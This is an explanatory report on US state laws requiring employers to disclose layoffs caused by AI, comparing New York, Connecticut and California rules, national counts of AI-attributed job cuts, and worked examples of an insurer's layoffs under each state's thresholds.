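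The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) is the most ambitious bill. It would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people because of AI. According to MultiState, displaced workers would get an extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and employers could owe up to $3,000 per affected worker for violations. An employer that violated the act when laying off 60 claims clerks could owe up to $180,000, compared with at most $30,000 under California's $500 daily penalty over a 60-day notice period.

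The extra benefits would give workers a reason to argue that they lost their jobs to AI, which they mostly lack under the three enacted rules. Workers would dispute their employers' answers and the state would have to investigate, so employers could no longer settle the question alone. The state would also have to treat people unequally. If a bank laid off two people on the same day, a loan clerk because of AI and a teller because business had fallen, the clerk could collect benefits for half a year longer, though the teller might have just as much trouble finding work.

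The bill would also give a tax credit of up to $750,000 to companies that use AI without shrinking their workforces. Some of that money would probably go to growing companies that never planned to cut jobs. FastDemocracy's *A 5316* shows no action on the bill since its referral to an Assembly committee on 23 June 2026. But New Jersey's legislative session runs through 2027, so legislators can still take it up.

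Another bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), would charge AI companies 5% of their revenues to help pay for retraining and other programmes. Employers with 100 or more workers would have to disclose layoffs attributable to AI, according to BillTrack50. The charge would not depend on what employers disclosed, so it would not give them a reason to hide these layoffs. LegiScan's *NJ S1840* lists the bill as pending in the Senate Labor Committee, where it has been since January 2026. By contrast, MultiState describes a Mississippi bill that would have taxed some employers up to $10,000 for each position they replaced with AI. An employer that admitted to replacing 60 clerks could have owed $600,000, which would have given it a strong reason to blame something else. The Mississippi bill gained little support.

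A simpler Illinois bill, *An Act concerning employment*, would require any public state report on mass layoffs or closings to give the reason for each one, including whether it was "substantially due to artificial intelligence". Readers could then compare AI as a cause with bankruptcies, relocations and lost contracts, which California's summaries of technology displacement notices won't necessarily allow. The reports might also show the reason beside the company's name, which would tempt companies that fear publicity to give a different one. The bill does not appear to have become law.

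Minnesota's bill would have entitled affected workers to 90 more days of paid employment and access to retraining, much like the automation displacement bill in New York. Neither bill has passed. LexisNexis quotes Elias Kahn, who manages its employment law products, as saying that no state had yet required private employers to soften the effects of AI on jobs.

### Whether federal law could override the state rules

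Congress can override (preempt) state laws, but the federal WARN Act allows states to add their own requirements. The three state rules would be at risk only if Congress passed a new law overriding them or a court found some other conflict with federal law.

President Donald Trump's administration has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the administration had threatened to cut funding to states whose rules could stifle innovation. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would still have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the law.

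The order partly targeted laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies that develop or use AI to disclose information. A government lawyer might try to argue that this covers layoff notices. The argument looks weak, because employers have had to disclose facts about their layoffs since 1988, and a statement that software replaced 60 clerks is another such fact. An employer might have a better case if the state made it accept a disputed view of what caused a layoff, but all three rules let the employer decide the cause for itself. Nobody appears to have challenged any of the rules in court.

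Congress has come closer to overriding state AI laws but hasn't done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans were again seeking support for language to block their enforcement, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

The June 2026 draft is narrower. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, a limit also reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Development means work before a model's release, such as training and testing. The draft expressly preserves state laws on the use of AI and laws that apply generally. Fisher Phillips concludes that state rules on employers' use of AI, including Connecticut's act, would remain in force.

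Layoff notices should be safe under that wording. Even if an AI company replaced its own programmers with its own model, California would be regulating what the company told the programmers, without restricting how it trained the model.

A broader ban could be a greater threat to these disclosure rules, depending on how Congress defined a state AI law. California's and Connecticut's statutes name AI, so a ban could easily cover them. The two states could argue that neither disclosure duty limits what AI a company may use, and that both also cover other technology. New York could make the same argument about its checkbox for "technological innovation or automation".

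### One national standard or separate state rules

Obernolte described his draft as a step towards "a clear federal framework" that would promote innovation and protect Americans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Michael Goldfarb, the employment lawyer who doubted the value of New York's checkbox, told Giella he would also like a national standard, but his suggestions were mostly about AI that helps decide whom to fire.

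Employers' strongest practical argument is that they must track different rules in each state. John Cernelich, a lawyer in Ohio, told Bloomberg Government that compliance gets more complicated as more states pass their own layoff laws. He found Ohio's new law so confusing that he wasn't sure whether it had expanded employers' duties. But Brooke Tabshouri, a lawyer who has worked on notices in several states, said "the bones of it are largely the same". A company that has already decided why it is cutting jobs can probably adapt a paragraph about AI for each state without much expense.

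The case for a national standard is stronger for collecting data. A company with offices in New York, Connecticut and California could lay off the same kind of worker in each for the same reason and correctly give the states different answers. Policymakers would learn very little from adding those answers together. A national rule with one test of cause would produce comparable figures and cover the many states that don't ask about AI.

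States can act sooner than Congress and learn from each other's mistakes. In New York, a year passed without any employer ticking the box for AI-related layoffs, which is a good reason for other states to require a written answer. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center told Bloomberg Government that advocates were urging states to fill gaps in the WARN Act until Congress changed it, partly because people find new jobs more easily while they still have one. Congress could take a long time to act. In September 2026, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but doubted that they would do so quickly. The same month, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, some House Democrats called on Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

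The June draft would set a national minimum for AI disclosure and let states require more, as Congress did with layoff notice in 1988. That would protect California's more detailed rule and give workers in other states some information, but it would not give employers the single standard many of them want. An employer in Los Angeles would have to decide for the federal statement whether AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, and for the state statement whether AI or other automation had caused it "in whole or in substantial part." The federal guidance could help with the first question, but it would not bind California on the second.

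## Other counts of AI-related job losses

The state rules and the bills in Congress all depend on employers to say whether AI caused a layoff. The best-known national figures are also based on what companies tell the public. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI. Economists who study employment data rather than employers' stated reasons also find losses, but mainly in a few industries and among young workers.

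### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

The figure of 142,393 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced. CME Group (2026) says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labor departments, but the firm also uses company announcements and union press releases.

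Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and Giella puts AI's share at 21%. In the same months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, about 5% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Cuts attributed to AI therefore rose by 160% while total cuts fell by 41%.

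The 2025 total was unusually large because the federal government was cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Without them, AI's share for 2025 would have been 6% instead of 4.5%, so most of the rise to 21% came from employers citing AI more often.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns reasons for job cuts based on what employers say. Its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes two cases from that month. Visa announced a 7% cut in staff and linked it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so the firm counted those jobs under AI. Montefiore, the Bronx hospital, had eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, hospital leaders called this misleading, and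 the hospital did not make clear which product it was using. The firm put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", its category for cases where an employer blames new technology but only alludes to AI.

The totals therefore depend on companies' choice of words. In 2025 the firm put 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category. Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026) calculated that adding them would raise AI's share of the year's cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%. In the first seven months of 2026, the category contained only the 12 nurses. Some employers that would have blamed "new technology" in 2025 may have said "AI" in 2026. This could explain only part of the increase, because employers cited AI for 112,713 cuts in those seven months, compared with about 75,000 in the two categories together in all of 2025.

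The firm assigns each job cut a single reason, and the figures for all the reasons in the July report add up to the total. When AI replaces only some of the people in a layoff, the firm therefore has to attribute all of the cuts to AI or none of them, unless the company announces how many jobs each reason accounts for. New York's form has the same problem.

The firm also records the announced figure even when the cuts will take years to complete. In November 2026, 20,992 cuts were attributed to AI, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That month Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. If the firm counted Procter & Gamble's plan under AI, as seems likely,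 many of the jobs in the November figure may still exist in 2028.

A few large announcements can also account for much of a year's total. May and November together made up 42% of the cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

Finally, the AI category seems to include jobs that companies cut to pay for AI. In April, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Someone who loses a job this way might fairly call it an AI layoff, but retraining for work that AI can't do wouldn't address the cause, because AI never took over the job.

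### Goldman's count and the problem of repeated data

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. This is an average of about 5,000 a month.

Goldman and Challenger both count only layoffs for which a company named AI as the reason, so it would be a mistake to treat their counts as independent. Challenger's total from 2023 through October 2026 is about 193,000, and the two counts for October 2026 are nearly identical, at about 1,200 and 1,265. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts. Goldman may be using many of the same announcements as Challenger.

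*The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a post on a personal blog, treats as an outside check on Challenger's count an estimate that also relies on Challenger's data. It cites the consultancy Oxford Economics as estimating that AI accounted for about 4.5% of layoffs in 2025. Challenger's own numbers give the same share, and Fortune (2026) reports that Oxford's analysis used Challenger's data.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger's count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut. The same is true of Goldman's count.

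### Why the national counts don't match New York's filings

The blog post also compares Challenger's 54,836 AI-related cuts in 2025 with the absence of any in New York's filings, and concludes that companies' public statements are inconsistent with their legal filings. At 4.5%, AI-related cuts would account for roughly 1,270 of the nearly 28,300 workers covered by New York's notices in about a year, but there are several reasons not to expect that many, even if every employer was honest.

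Challenger assigns a cut to either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. If a Manhattan bank announces 1,000 cuts without saying where, they may all appear under New York, even if most of the people work in Texas. By Challenger's count, New York employers announced 76,038 cuts in the first seven months of 2025. State layoff notices covered only 21,461 workers in all of 2025, according to *New York Labor Disruption* by layofftracker.us, an unofficial tracker.

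AI-related job cuts are also unlikely to be spread evenly across states. Andy Challenger said in August 2026 that they had been limited outside the technology sector. California had 20% of all announced job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, Washington State had 8% and New York had 5%. If a few technology companies made most of the AI-related cuts, a state could easily have none in a given year.

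The dates differ too. Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's plan in November 2026, but the company owes notice only shortly before each layoff large enough to require it. It may never owe notice for some of the jobs, since it could eliminate them by not replacing people who retire.

The mismatch also appears nationally. In May 2026, when employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts, the number of workers who received layoff notices fell slightly, according to Revelio Labs' *Mass-layoff Notices* (2026). Revelio, which sells workforce data, found that the notices were concentrated in transportation, mainly because Spirit Airlines was shutting down. Companies may have sent notices for the AI-related cuts in later months, or made the cuts in ways that required no notice.

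### When the government asked employers for reasons

Until 2013, the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics had a more systematic way of finding out why employers laid people off. Under its Mass Layoff Statistics programme, state agencies contacted an employer if at least 50 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits against it within five weeks. They asked whether the job losses would last more than 30 days and, if so, how many people had lost their jobs and why. The bureau's *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) describes the method and gives the last full year of results.

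This had two advantages over layoff notices. The state learned of the layoff from workers' claims, so an employer couldn't stay out of the data by failing to send a notice. The state also asked each employer for a reason, so it could distinguish employers that refused to answer from those that answered "no", whereas on New York's form both can appear as an empty box.

Very few employers blamed technology for layoffs. In 2012 the programme recorded 6,500 large layoffs, in which 1,257,212 people lost their jobs, at least temporarily. Employers attributed ten of these layoffs to "automation/technological advances", which accounted for 1,613 job losses, or about one in 800. They gave the same reason for nine layoffs in 2010 and eight in 2011.

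Many of the 2012 layoffs were seasonal, such as those of school bus drivers in summer, and some had no stated reason. Leaving out both groups raises automation's share to only about one job loss in 400.

The true share was probably higher. The published figures list one main reason for each layoff, and employers often automate for another reason, such as saving money. An insurer that replaced clerks with software could then have truthfully answered "cost cutting", a category with 32,017 job losses, or "reorganization or restructuring", with 44,088. The automation category also belonged to a group called "production specific", along with strikes and shortages of materials, which suggests its designers were thinking more of factories than offices.

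In interviews with the state, employers refused to give a reason for 303 of the layoffs in 2012 and said they didn't know the reason for another 697. Those 1,000 layoffs put 198,255 people out of work. If automation caused even 1% of these job losses, counting them would have more than doubled the total attributed to automation.

The old figures make New York's result less surprising. In 2012, employers gave automation as the reason for about 0.3% of non-seasonal layoffs with a known reason. If each of the 162 employers that filed notices in New York had the same 0.3% chance of blaming automation, there is about a 60% chance that none would. New York's question arguably also covers layoffs in which technology was not the main reason, and AI is much better than it was in 2012, so more employers should have answered "yes". But employers were reluctant to name technology before anyone worried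 about headlines on AI. Fear of publicity probably wasn't the main cause either, because BLS withheld figures that did not meet its disclosure standards. Employers may not think of automation as the reason for a layoff when they can name the savings or reorganisation it made possible.

The programme could also add questions about new concerns. In 2004, when people worried about companies moving jobs abroad, BLS began asking employers whether they had moved work to another location or company, whether the work had gone overseas, and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move. A similar question about AI could show how many of the jobs cut in a larger layoff had been taken over by AI, which New York's form and Connecticut's statute do not require employers to report.

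Across-the-board federal spending cuts in March 2013 required BLS to cut more than $30 million, or 5% of its budget, by the end of September. It eliminated mass-layoff statistics and its data on "green jobs" to protect its core programmes. The mass-layoff programme had stopped once before. The Labor Department's training agency had paid for it since 1994, but that funding ended in December 2002 and BLS could not find a replacement (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2003). The programme later resumed. *Mass Layoff Statistics*, part of the BLS handbook of methods, still lists it as eliminated.

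### Why companies exaggerate or hide AI's role

AI-washing means blaming AI for job cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. Companies have an incentive to do this because saying that AI can now do the work sounds modern and efficient, while saying that they hired too many people or are losing customers admits a problem.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, advises people to read past the headline of such announcements. He told Fortune that companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work, and that they say it "because that's what they think investors want to hear". A few decades ago, he said, share prices rose on news of layoffs until investors realised that some companies weren't carrying them out. Investors may eventually become just as sceptical of layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

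It is harder to measure how common AI-washing is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé website, in which 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This is weak evidence because hiring managers often don't decide on layoffs or write the announcements, and a company can emphasise AI when it really is one of the reasons. Résumé websites also benefit from surveys that attract attention. The result supports the idea that AI-washing happens, but 59% is not a reliable estimate of how often.

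Companies also have reasons not to mention AI. Andy Challenger said in August 2026 that citing AI can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees. He said companies had moved from hedging to citing AI aggressively, but he expected them to become more careful again as regulations took shape. If he is right, the state disclosure rules could make his firm's count less useful. A company that tells investors AI is replacing its claims clerks, but leaves AI out of its notice to the state, creates evidence against itself, and the easiest way to avoid this is to stop mentioning AI to investors too.

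Amazon's layoffs show how hard it can be to determine the reason for job cuts from public statements. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, a few months after its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the workforce. But Jassy said these cuts were "not even really AI-driven", according to *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, and reporters called them an AI layoff anyway. Jassy may have played down AI's role, or the reporters may have exaggerated it.

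Employers can also understate AI's role without hiding anything, because of how they time layoffs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Suppose a bank installs software that could replace 60 loan clerks, keeps them while business is good, and lays them off in the next recession. The clerks lose their jobs that year because of the recession, but the bank won't hire them back because the software can do their work. The bank could honestly cite either cause. Most managers would probably choose the recession, which is more recent and attracts less blame.

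Surveys of people with less at stake tend to find a smaller role for AI. In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation, according to *U. S. Labor is Down Sizing*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear that republished the findings. These workers had no need to impress investors, but they may not have known why they were chosen, particularly if their employer told them only that it was restructuring.

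*The AI Layoff Taxonomy* reports a similar result from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of employers, in which 1% of service firms said they had laid people off because of AI. This percentage is a share of firms, whereas the earlier one is a share of laid-off workers. If the 1% of firms included a few very large ones, they could account for much more than 1% of layoffs.

A survey of 750 chief financial officers projected 502,000 AI-driven job cuts in 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. By the end of November, employers had publicly attributed fewer than a third as many to AI. The executives may have expected too much of the technology, or companies may have made many of the cuts without announcing them or mentioning AI.

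### Estimates that don't depend on stated reasons

Economists can compare workers in different occupations instead of relying on the reasons companies give for layoffs. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment should be weaker in occupations where AI can do much of the work than in those where it can't.

An August 2026 study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal.

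Companies could have produced the whole gap of 190 by hiring fewer graduates, without laying anyone off. In that case, no employer would have had to send a layoff notice or make an announcement. The study is particularly useful because it covers job losses that the other counts leave out.

Its weak point is the phrase "would otherwise have been", because nobody can observe how many young people would have had these jobs without AI. Researchers have to estimate that number from other workers or earlier trends. If technology companies were hiring fewer graduates because they had expanded too fast a few years before, some of the gap would not be due to AI. Young programmers would be especially likely to be hurt by both AI and that hiring slowdown.

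Goldman's economists instead compared industries and found that, outside manufacturing, those using more AI had weaker job growth, and that higher AI use also went with higher unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that the bank calls the relationship statistically significant, which means coincidence is unlikely, but some other cause could still be affecting the same industries. AI is plausibly at least part of the cause, because the weakness was greatest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, where AI tools have become good at the work.

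Goldman also modeled AI's net effect on jobs in the industries it touches and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. In the first half of the year, employers attributed an average of about 17,000 announced job cuts a month to AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Goldman's subtracts jobs that AI creates and the employers' includes cuts planned for later years. Still, they are close enough to suggest that the total employers attributed to AI is not wildly wrong, even if they gave the wrong reason for many individual cuts.

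At 11,000 a month, AI-related losses would total about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of all US payroll jobs, which helps explain why other economists see little effect nationally. Asked about claims that AI is replacing workers en masse, Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labour market analytics company, told *Human Resources Director* that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's own research in August called the effects on hiring "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to a Goldman memo.

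Young workers can lose many jobs even if total employment barely falls. If workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI made up 1% of the workforce, a 19% drop in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.2%. A few months of ordinary hiring elsewhere could offset that loss.

The overall effect is also small partly because many workplaces don't use AI yet. Only a quarter of US establishments used it in late 2026, according to the Census Bureau. Over half of establishments with more than 250 employees expected to use it within six months. Establishments of this size are also the most likely to owe a layoff notice, so notices may capture more of AI's effects as its use spreads, provided that employers answer the question about AI.

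### What layoff notices leave out

Layoff notices and Challenger's count miss different job losses, although neither includes many that happen quietly.

| Job loss | In a layoff notice? | In Challenger's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Small layoff | Usually not | Only if it becomes public |
| Voluntary buyout | Usually not | Yes, if the company announces it |
| Worker who leaves and is not replaced | No | Usually not |
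| Contractor's staff after a client adopts AI | Only if the contractor owes notice | Probably as a lost contract |
| Large layoff without the required notice | No | Only if it becomes public |

Small layoffs may be especially important for office work. In November 2025 the jobs website Glassdoor warned of "forever layoffs", small cuts that continue through the year and draw little press coverage, according to Fortune (2025). As of July 2026, for example, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded only one health care layoff that an employer attributed to AI, when a California telehealth company cut 39 jobs in October 2025. A mass layoff in California means at least 50 jobs, so the state's new rule would not have required the company to disclose anything unless it was also closing or moving the site.

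Attrition and unfilled jobs are a larger gap, because both the state notices and the national counts omit them. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count of 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises, and teams that shrink as people leave. California's legislators considered requiring employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, but dropped the requirement before passing SB 951.

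Challenger's count, like the notices, can miss AI's role in job cuts when work is outsourced. If a client replaces a call-centre company with a chatbot, the company will probably cite only the lost contract when it announces layoffs. Employers cited lost contracts for 40,758 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, but most of those probably had nothing to do with AI, since clients often change suppliers.

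The notices also don't cover employers that break the law by not sending one. The analysis of Alabama notices since 1998, which found that most employers gave less than the required 60 days' notice, covered only employers that sent notices. Measuring how many send none would take a separate list of the layoffs that required a notice.

The BLS programme used to provide something close to such a list. It counted 69,307 people who lost their jobs in New York layoffs in 2012, more than three times the number of workers in the state's notices for 2025. Evasion probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the economy was weaker in 2012 and the programme included seasonal layoffs and others too short to require notice. Calculating a proper compliance rate would require matching the notices with individual layoffs from the same year.

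States still have the information to do this. California's EDD runs the unemployment insurance programme and receives the layoff notices, so it could look for employers with 50 new claims in five weeks that filed no notice. It could then ask them what happened, including whether software now does the work.

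## The same layoff under the three states' rules

An insurer that lays off 60 people because AI has taken over their work may have to disclose this in all three states or only in California, depending on how many other people work at the office. Even when all three rules apply, the same layoff can count as AI-related under one state's test of cause but not under another's.

Insurers have become a realistic example. Giella reports that Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, said of the November 2026 figures that insurers and consumer products makers, "not just technology companies", were citing AI.

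In this example, the employer gives notice in 2027, when all three rules will be in force. Connecticut has no thresholds of its own, so its column in the table lists the federal ones.

| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Question on the labor department's online form | Public Act 26-15 | SB 951, which amends Cal/WARN |
| Start date | March 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
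| Employers covered | 50 full-time workers in the state | 100 full-time workers | Sites with 75 people in the past year, including part-timers |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers if they are 33% of the site, or 250; closures from 25 | 50 workers if they are 33% of the site, or 500; closures from 50 | 50 workers in 30 days; closures of any size |
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Test of cause | "Technological innovation or automation" played a part (accounts of the wording differ) | "Related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change | AI or automation replacing jobs is the cause "in whole or in substantial part" |
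| Detail required | Type of technology | Whether the layoffs are related | Number, occupation and location of jobs; functions; type of technology |
| Who sees the answer | Labor department; perhaps not workers | Labor department; perhaps not workers | Workers, EDD, local board and local officials |
| Sanction for a missing answer | None specific to the question | None | No set amount, but the Labor Commissioner can issue a citation |

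### Three layoffs at one insurer

The insurer in these examples has 600 employees, all full-time to begin with, and has adopted AI to handle claims. It plans to cut jobs on 1 June 2027 at one office, which could be in any of the three states.

In the first layoff, the insurer cuts 60 of the office's 150 workers, or 40%, and all three states' rules apply. The layoff meets both federal tests, which are 50 workers and 33%, so a Connecticut employer would have to answer the state's question. It also meets New York's tests of 25 workers and 33%. California requires only that at least 50 people lose their jobs at a site with at least 75.

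Part-time workers can change this result. New York State Senate's *Section 860-A* leaves out anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week and recent hires who fail the six-month test. Federal law has the same two tests, according to *New York Layoff Laws*, a guide from the legal publisher Nolo. If 30 of the 150 workers are part-time in this sense, and 12 of those 30 lose their jobs, the layoff counts as 48 of 120. That is still 40%, enough in New York, but 48 is below the federal minimum of 50, so a Connecticut employer would not have to answer.

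California counts part-time workers, but a worker must have been in the job for at least six of the past twelve months to count towards the threshold of 50. If the 12 part-timers have been there for years, all 60 people count. If they are recent hires, only 48 do, and California's rule doesn't apply either.

Employers apply the six-month test on the day notice is due. For a layoff on 1 June, that is 3 March in New York and 2 April under federal law. A clerk who started on 1 October 2026 will have worked five months by the first date and six by the second, so she would count towards the size of the layoff under the federal Act but not in New York. She would still be entitled to notice in New York if the layoff was large enough without her, because the state regulations, as published on Justia, require employers to notify part-timers too.

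In the second layoff, the insurer cuts 40 of 100 workers. The share is again 40%, but 40 people are too few to trigger the federal Act or California's rule, so only New York's rule applies. If 16 of the 40 were part-time, 24 would count, and the insurer wouldn't have to disclose anything in any of the three states. The same would be true if the insurer were consolidating its offices and offered 16 of the 40 a transfer within commuting distance, because New York doesn't count those workers as losing their jobs.

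Remote workers who keep their jobs could also put this layoff below New York's threshold. If another 25 claims handlers work from home but are based at the office, the insurer is cutting 40 of 125 workers, or 32%.

A second round of cuts could trigger Connecticut's rule. If the insurer lays off another 15 people within 90 days, the federal total is 55 of the original 100, unless the insurer shows that the rounds had separate causes. The insurer therefore has a reason to attribute one round to AI and the other to falling sales. California doesn't add up rounds in this way. In a commentary published by Reuters (2026) while SB 951 was pending, a lawyer warned that AI-driven changes may not "fit neatly" into Cal/WARN's categories, even when they add up to large job losses.

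The third layoff cuts 60 of an office's 300 jobs, or 20%. California has no percentage test, so its rule applies. The federal Act and New York both set a 33% threshold, which is 99 jobs at this office, so neither covers the layoff. New York's statute requires a layoff to meet both that percentage and a minimum of 25 workers, unless it reaches 250 people. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* instead describes the threshold as 25 workers "or" a third of the site, which would include this layoff.

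This result assumes that the office keeps a working claims team. If the 60 people are the whole team, the insurer has probably closed a unit. Closures have no percentage test, so all three rules would then apply.

The insurer might argue that the unit is still open because software is processing claims there. A court may well reject this, since the notice is meant to warn people who are losing their jobs. The argument is stronger if the insurer keeps a dozen handlers for disputed claims.

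Part-time workers could also make the federal and New York rules apply to the third layoff. If 119 of the 300 workers are part-time and all of them keep their jobs, the insurer is laying off 60 of 181 full-time workers, or just over 33%.

### Changing the cause of the first layoff

All three rules apply to the first layoff. If AI takes over the work of all 60 people, it is easy to tell what the insurer should disclose. The table shows what it should probably disclose if the facts are less clear.

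| Reason for the 60 job cuts | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the work of 15 people, and falling sales explain the other 45 | Probably yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Sales fall, and the insurer decides to buy AI only after the layoff | No | No | No |
| The insurer plans the cuts around AI that it hasn't bought yet | Uncertain | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| The insurer needs the money for AI equipment that won't do these jobs | Uncertain | Probably yes | No |

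**AI replaces 15 of the 60.** Connecticut's test is the easiest to apply here because at least some of the layoffs are clearly related to the insurer's use of AI. In New York, the insurer should tick the box if technology only has to be a contributing cause, but National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether it has to be the sole cause.

In California, the insurer has to decide whether a quarter of the layoff is a "substantial part". The bill's history suggests AI doesn't have to be the main cause. In June 2026 the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the present wording to broaden it. An even earlier version used "directly and primarily" in its section on hiring. Legislators could have used similar words for layoffs if they had wanted to require that AI be the main cause.

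The workers could also argue that AI was a substantial cause of the mass layoff because there wouldn't have been one otherwise. Without the 15 jobs lost to AI, the insurer would have laid off 45 people, too few to count as a mass layoff in California. That number is also below the federal minimum of 50 and, at 30% of the office, below New York's percentage.

The insurer could reply that the same is true of falling sales, which caused three times as many job cuts. But a layoff can have two substantial causes, so the workers seem to have the better argument. Their argument would be weaker if falling sales had caused 85 of 100 job cuts, because the insurer would then have had to give notice anyway.

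In its separate rules on automated personnel decisions, Connecticut's act defines a "substantial" factor as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*). A California court wouldn't have to follow that definition, but a factor that increased a layoff from 45 people to 60 would probably meet it.

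If the insurer discloses AI's role, California's heading about technology displacement will be at the top of the notice to all 60 workers, including the 45 who lost their jobs because sales fell. The insurer would be wise to explain this in the notice.

**The insurer buys AI after the cuts.** Suppose sales fall, the insurer lays off 60 people, and a year later it buys AI claims software instead of rehiring them. AI didn't cause the layoff, so the truthful answer was no in all three states. None of the rules requires the insurer to change that answer later, even though AI is now the reason those jobs aren't returning.

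The answer is different if the insurer was already planning to buy the software. In California, it should disclose the plan if it knows what type of system it will use. Connecticut's question is about the employer's "use" of AI. The insurer could interpret that as present use only, but this reading is strained if the layoff and the purchase are parts of one plan. If New York's follow-up question is only about technology already in place, an employer could more reasonably leave the box empty there.

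New York's longer notice period can make this awkward for a company with offices in several states. If the insurer plans a layoff for 1 June 2027 and signs a software contract on 15 March, its New York notice will already have been due, but its California notice won't be due until 2 April. It could leave New York's box empty and then describe the software in detail to California. Both answers might be defensible when given, but a February memo recommending the software would make the New York answer look evasive.

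**The insurer cuts staff to pay for AI.** In this version, the insurer lays off 60 claims handlers to pay for computers that will run AI for pricing policies, and the remaining handlers take over the claims of those laid off. California's rule doesn't apply, because AI isn't replacing or automating the jobs. Connecticut's probably applies, since the layoff pays for the insurer's own use of AI. In New York, one could say that technological innovation contributed to the layoff, but few employers would think of a budget decision this way.

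AI is the only reason for the layoff in this version, yet California would receive an ordinary notice. The insurer might have had to disclose AI's role in the first version, where AI accounted for only a quarter of the job losses.

Connecticut's wording could cover a layoff in which AI only chose who had to leave. If sales explain all 60 cuts but software ranks the staff and recommends whom to dismiss, the layoffs are literally "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence". Legislators probably didn't intend this, since they wrote separate rules for such software. California also has separate rules for it, in SB 947. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a human reviewer will have to verify an automated decision to dismiss someone, using information from outside the system.

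### How an employer can decide and document the cause

Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour market analysts Lightcast say an employer that cites AI needs a plan naming the work AI will change, Human Resources Director reports. The insurer can sensibly prepare its layoff notice the same way, by listing the main tasks of each job it is cutting and recording whether software will take over each task, colleagues will absorb it, or nobody will need to do it any more. It can then apply each state's test to the same list.

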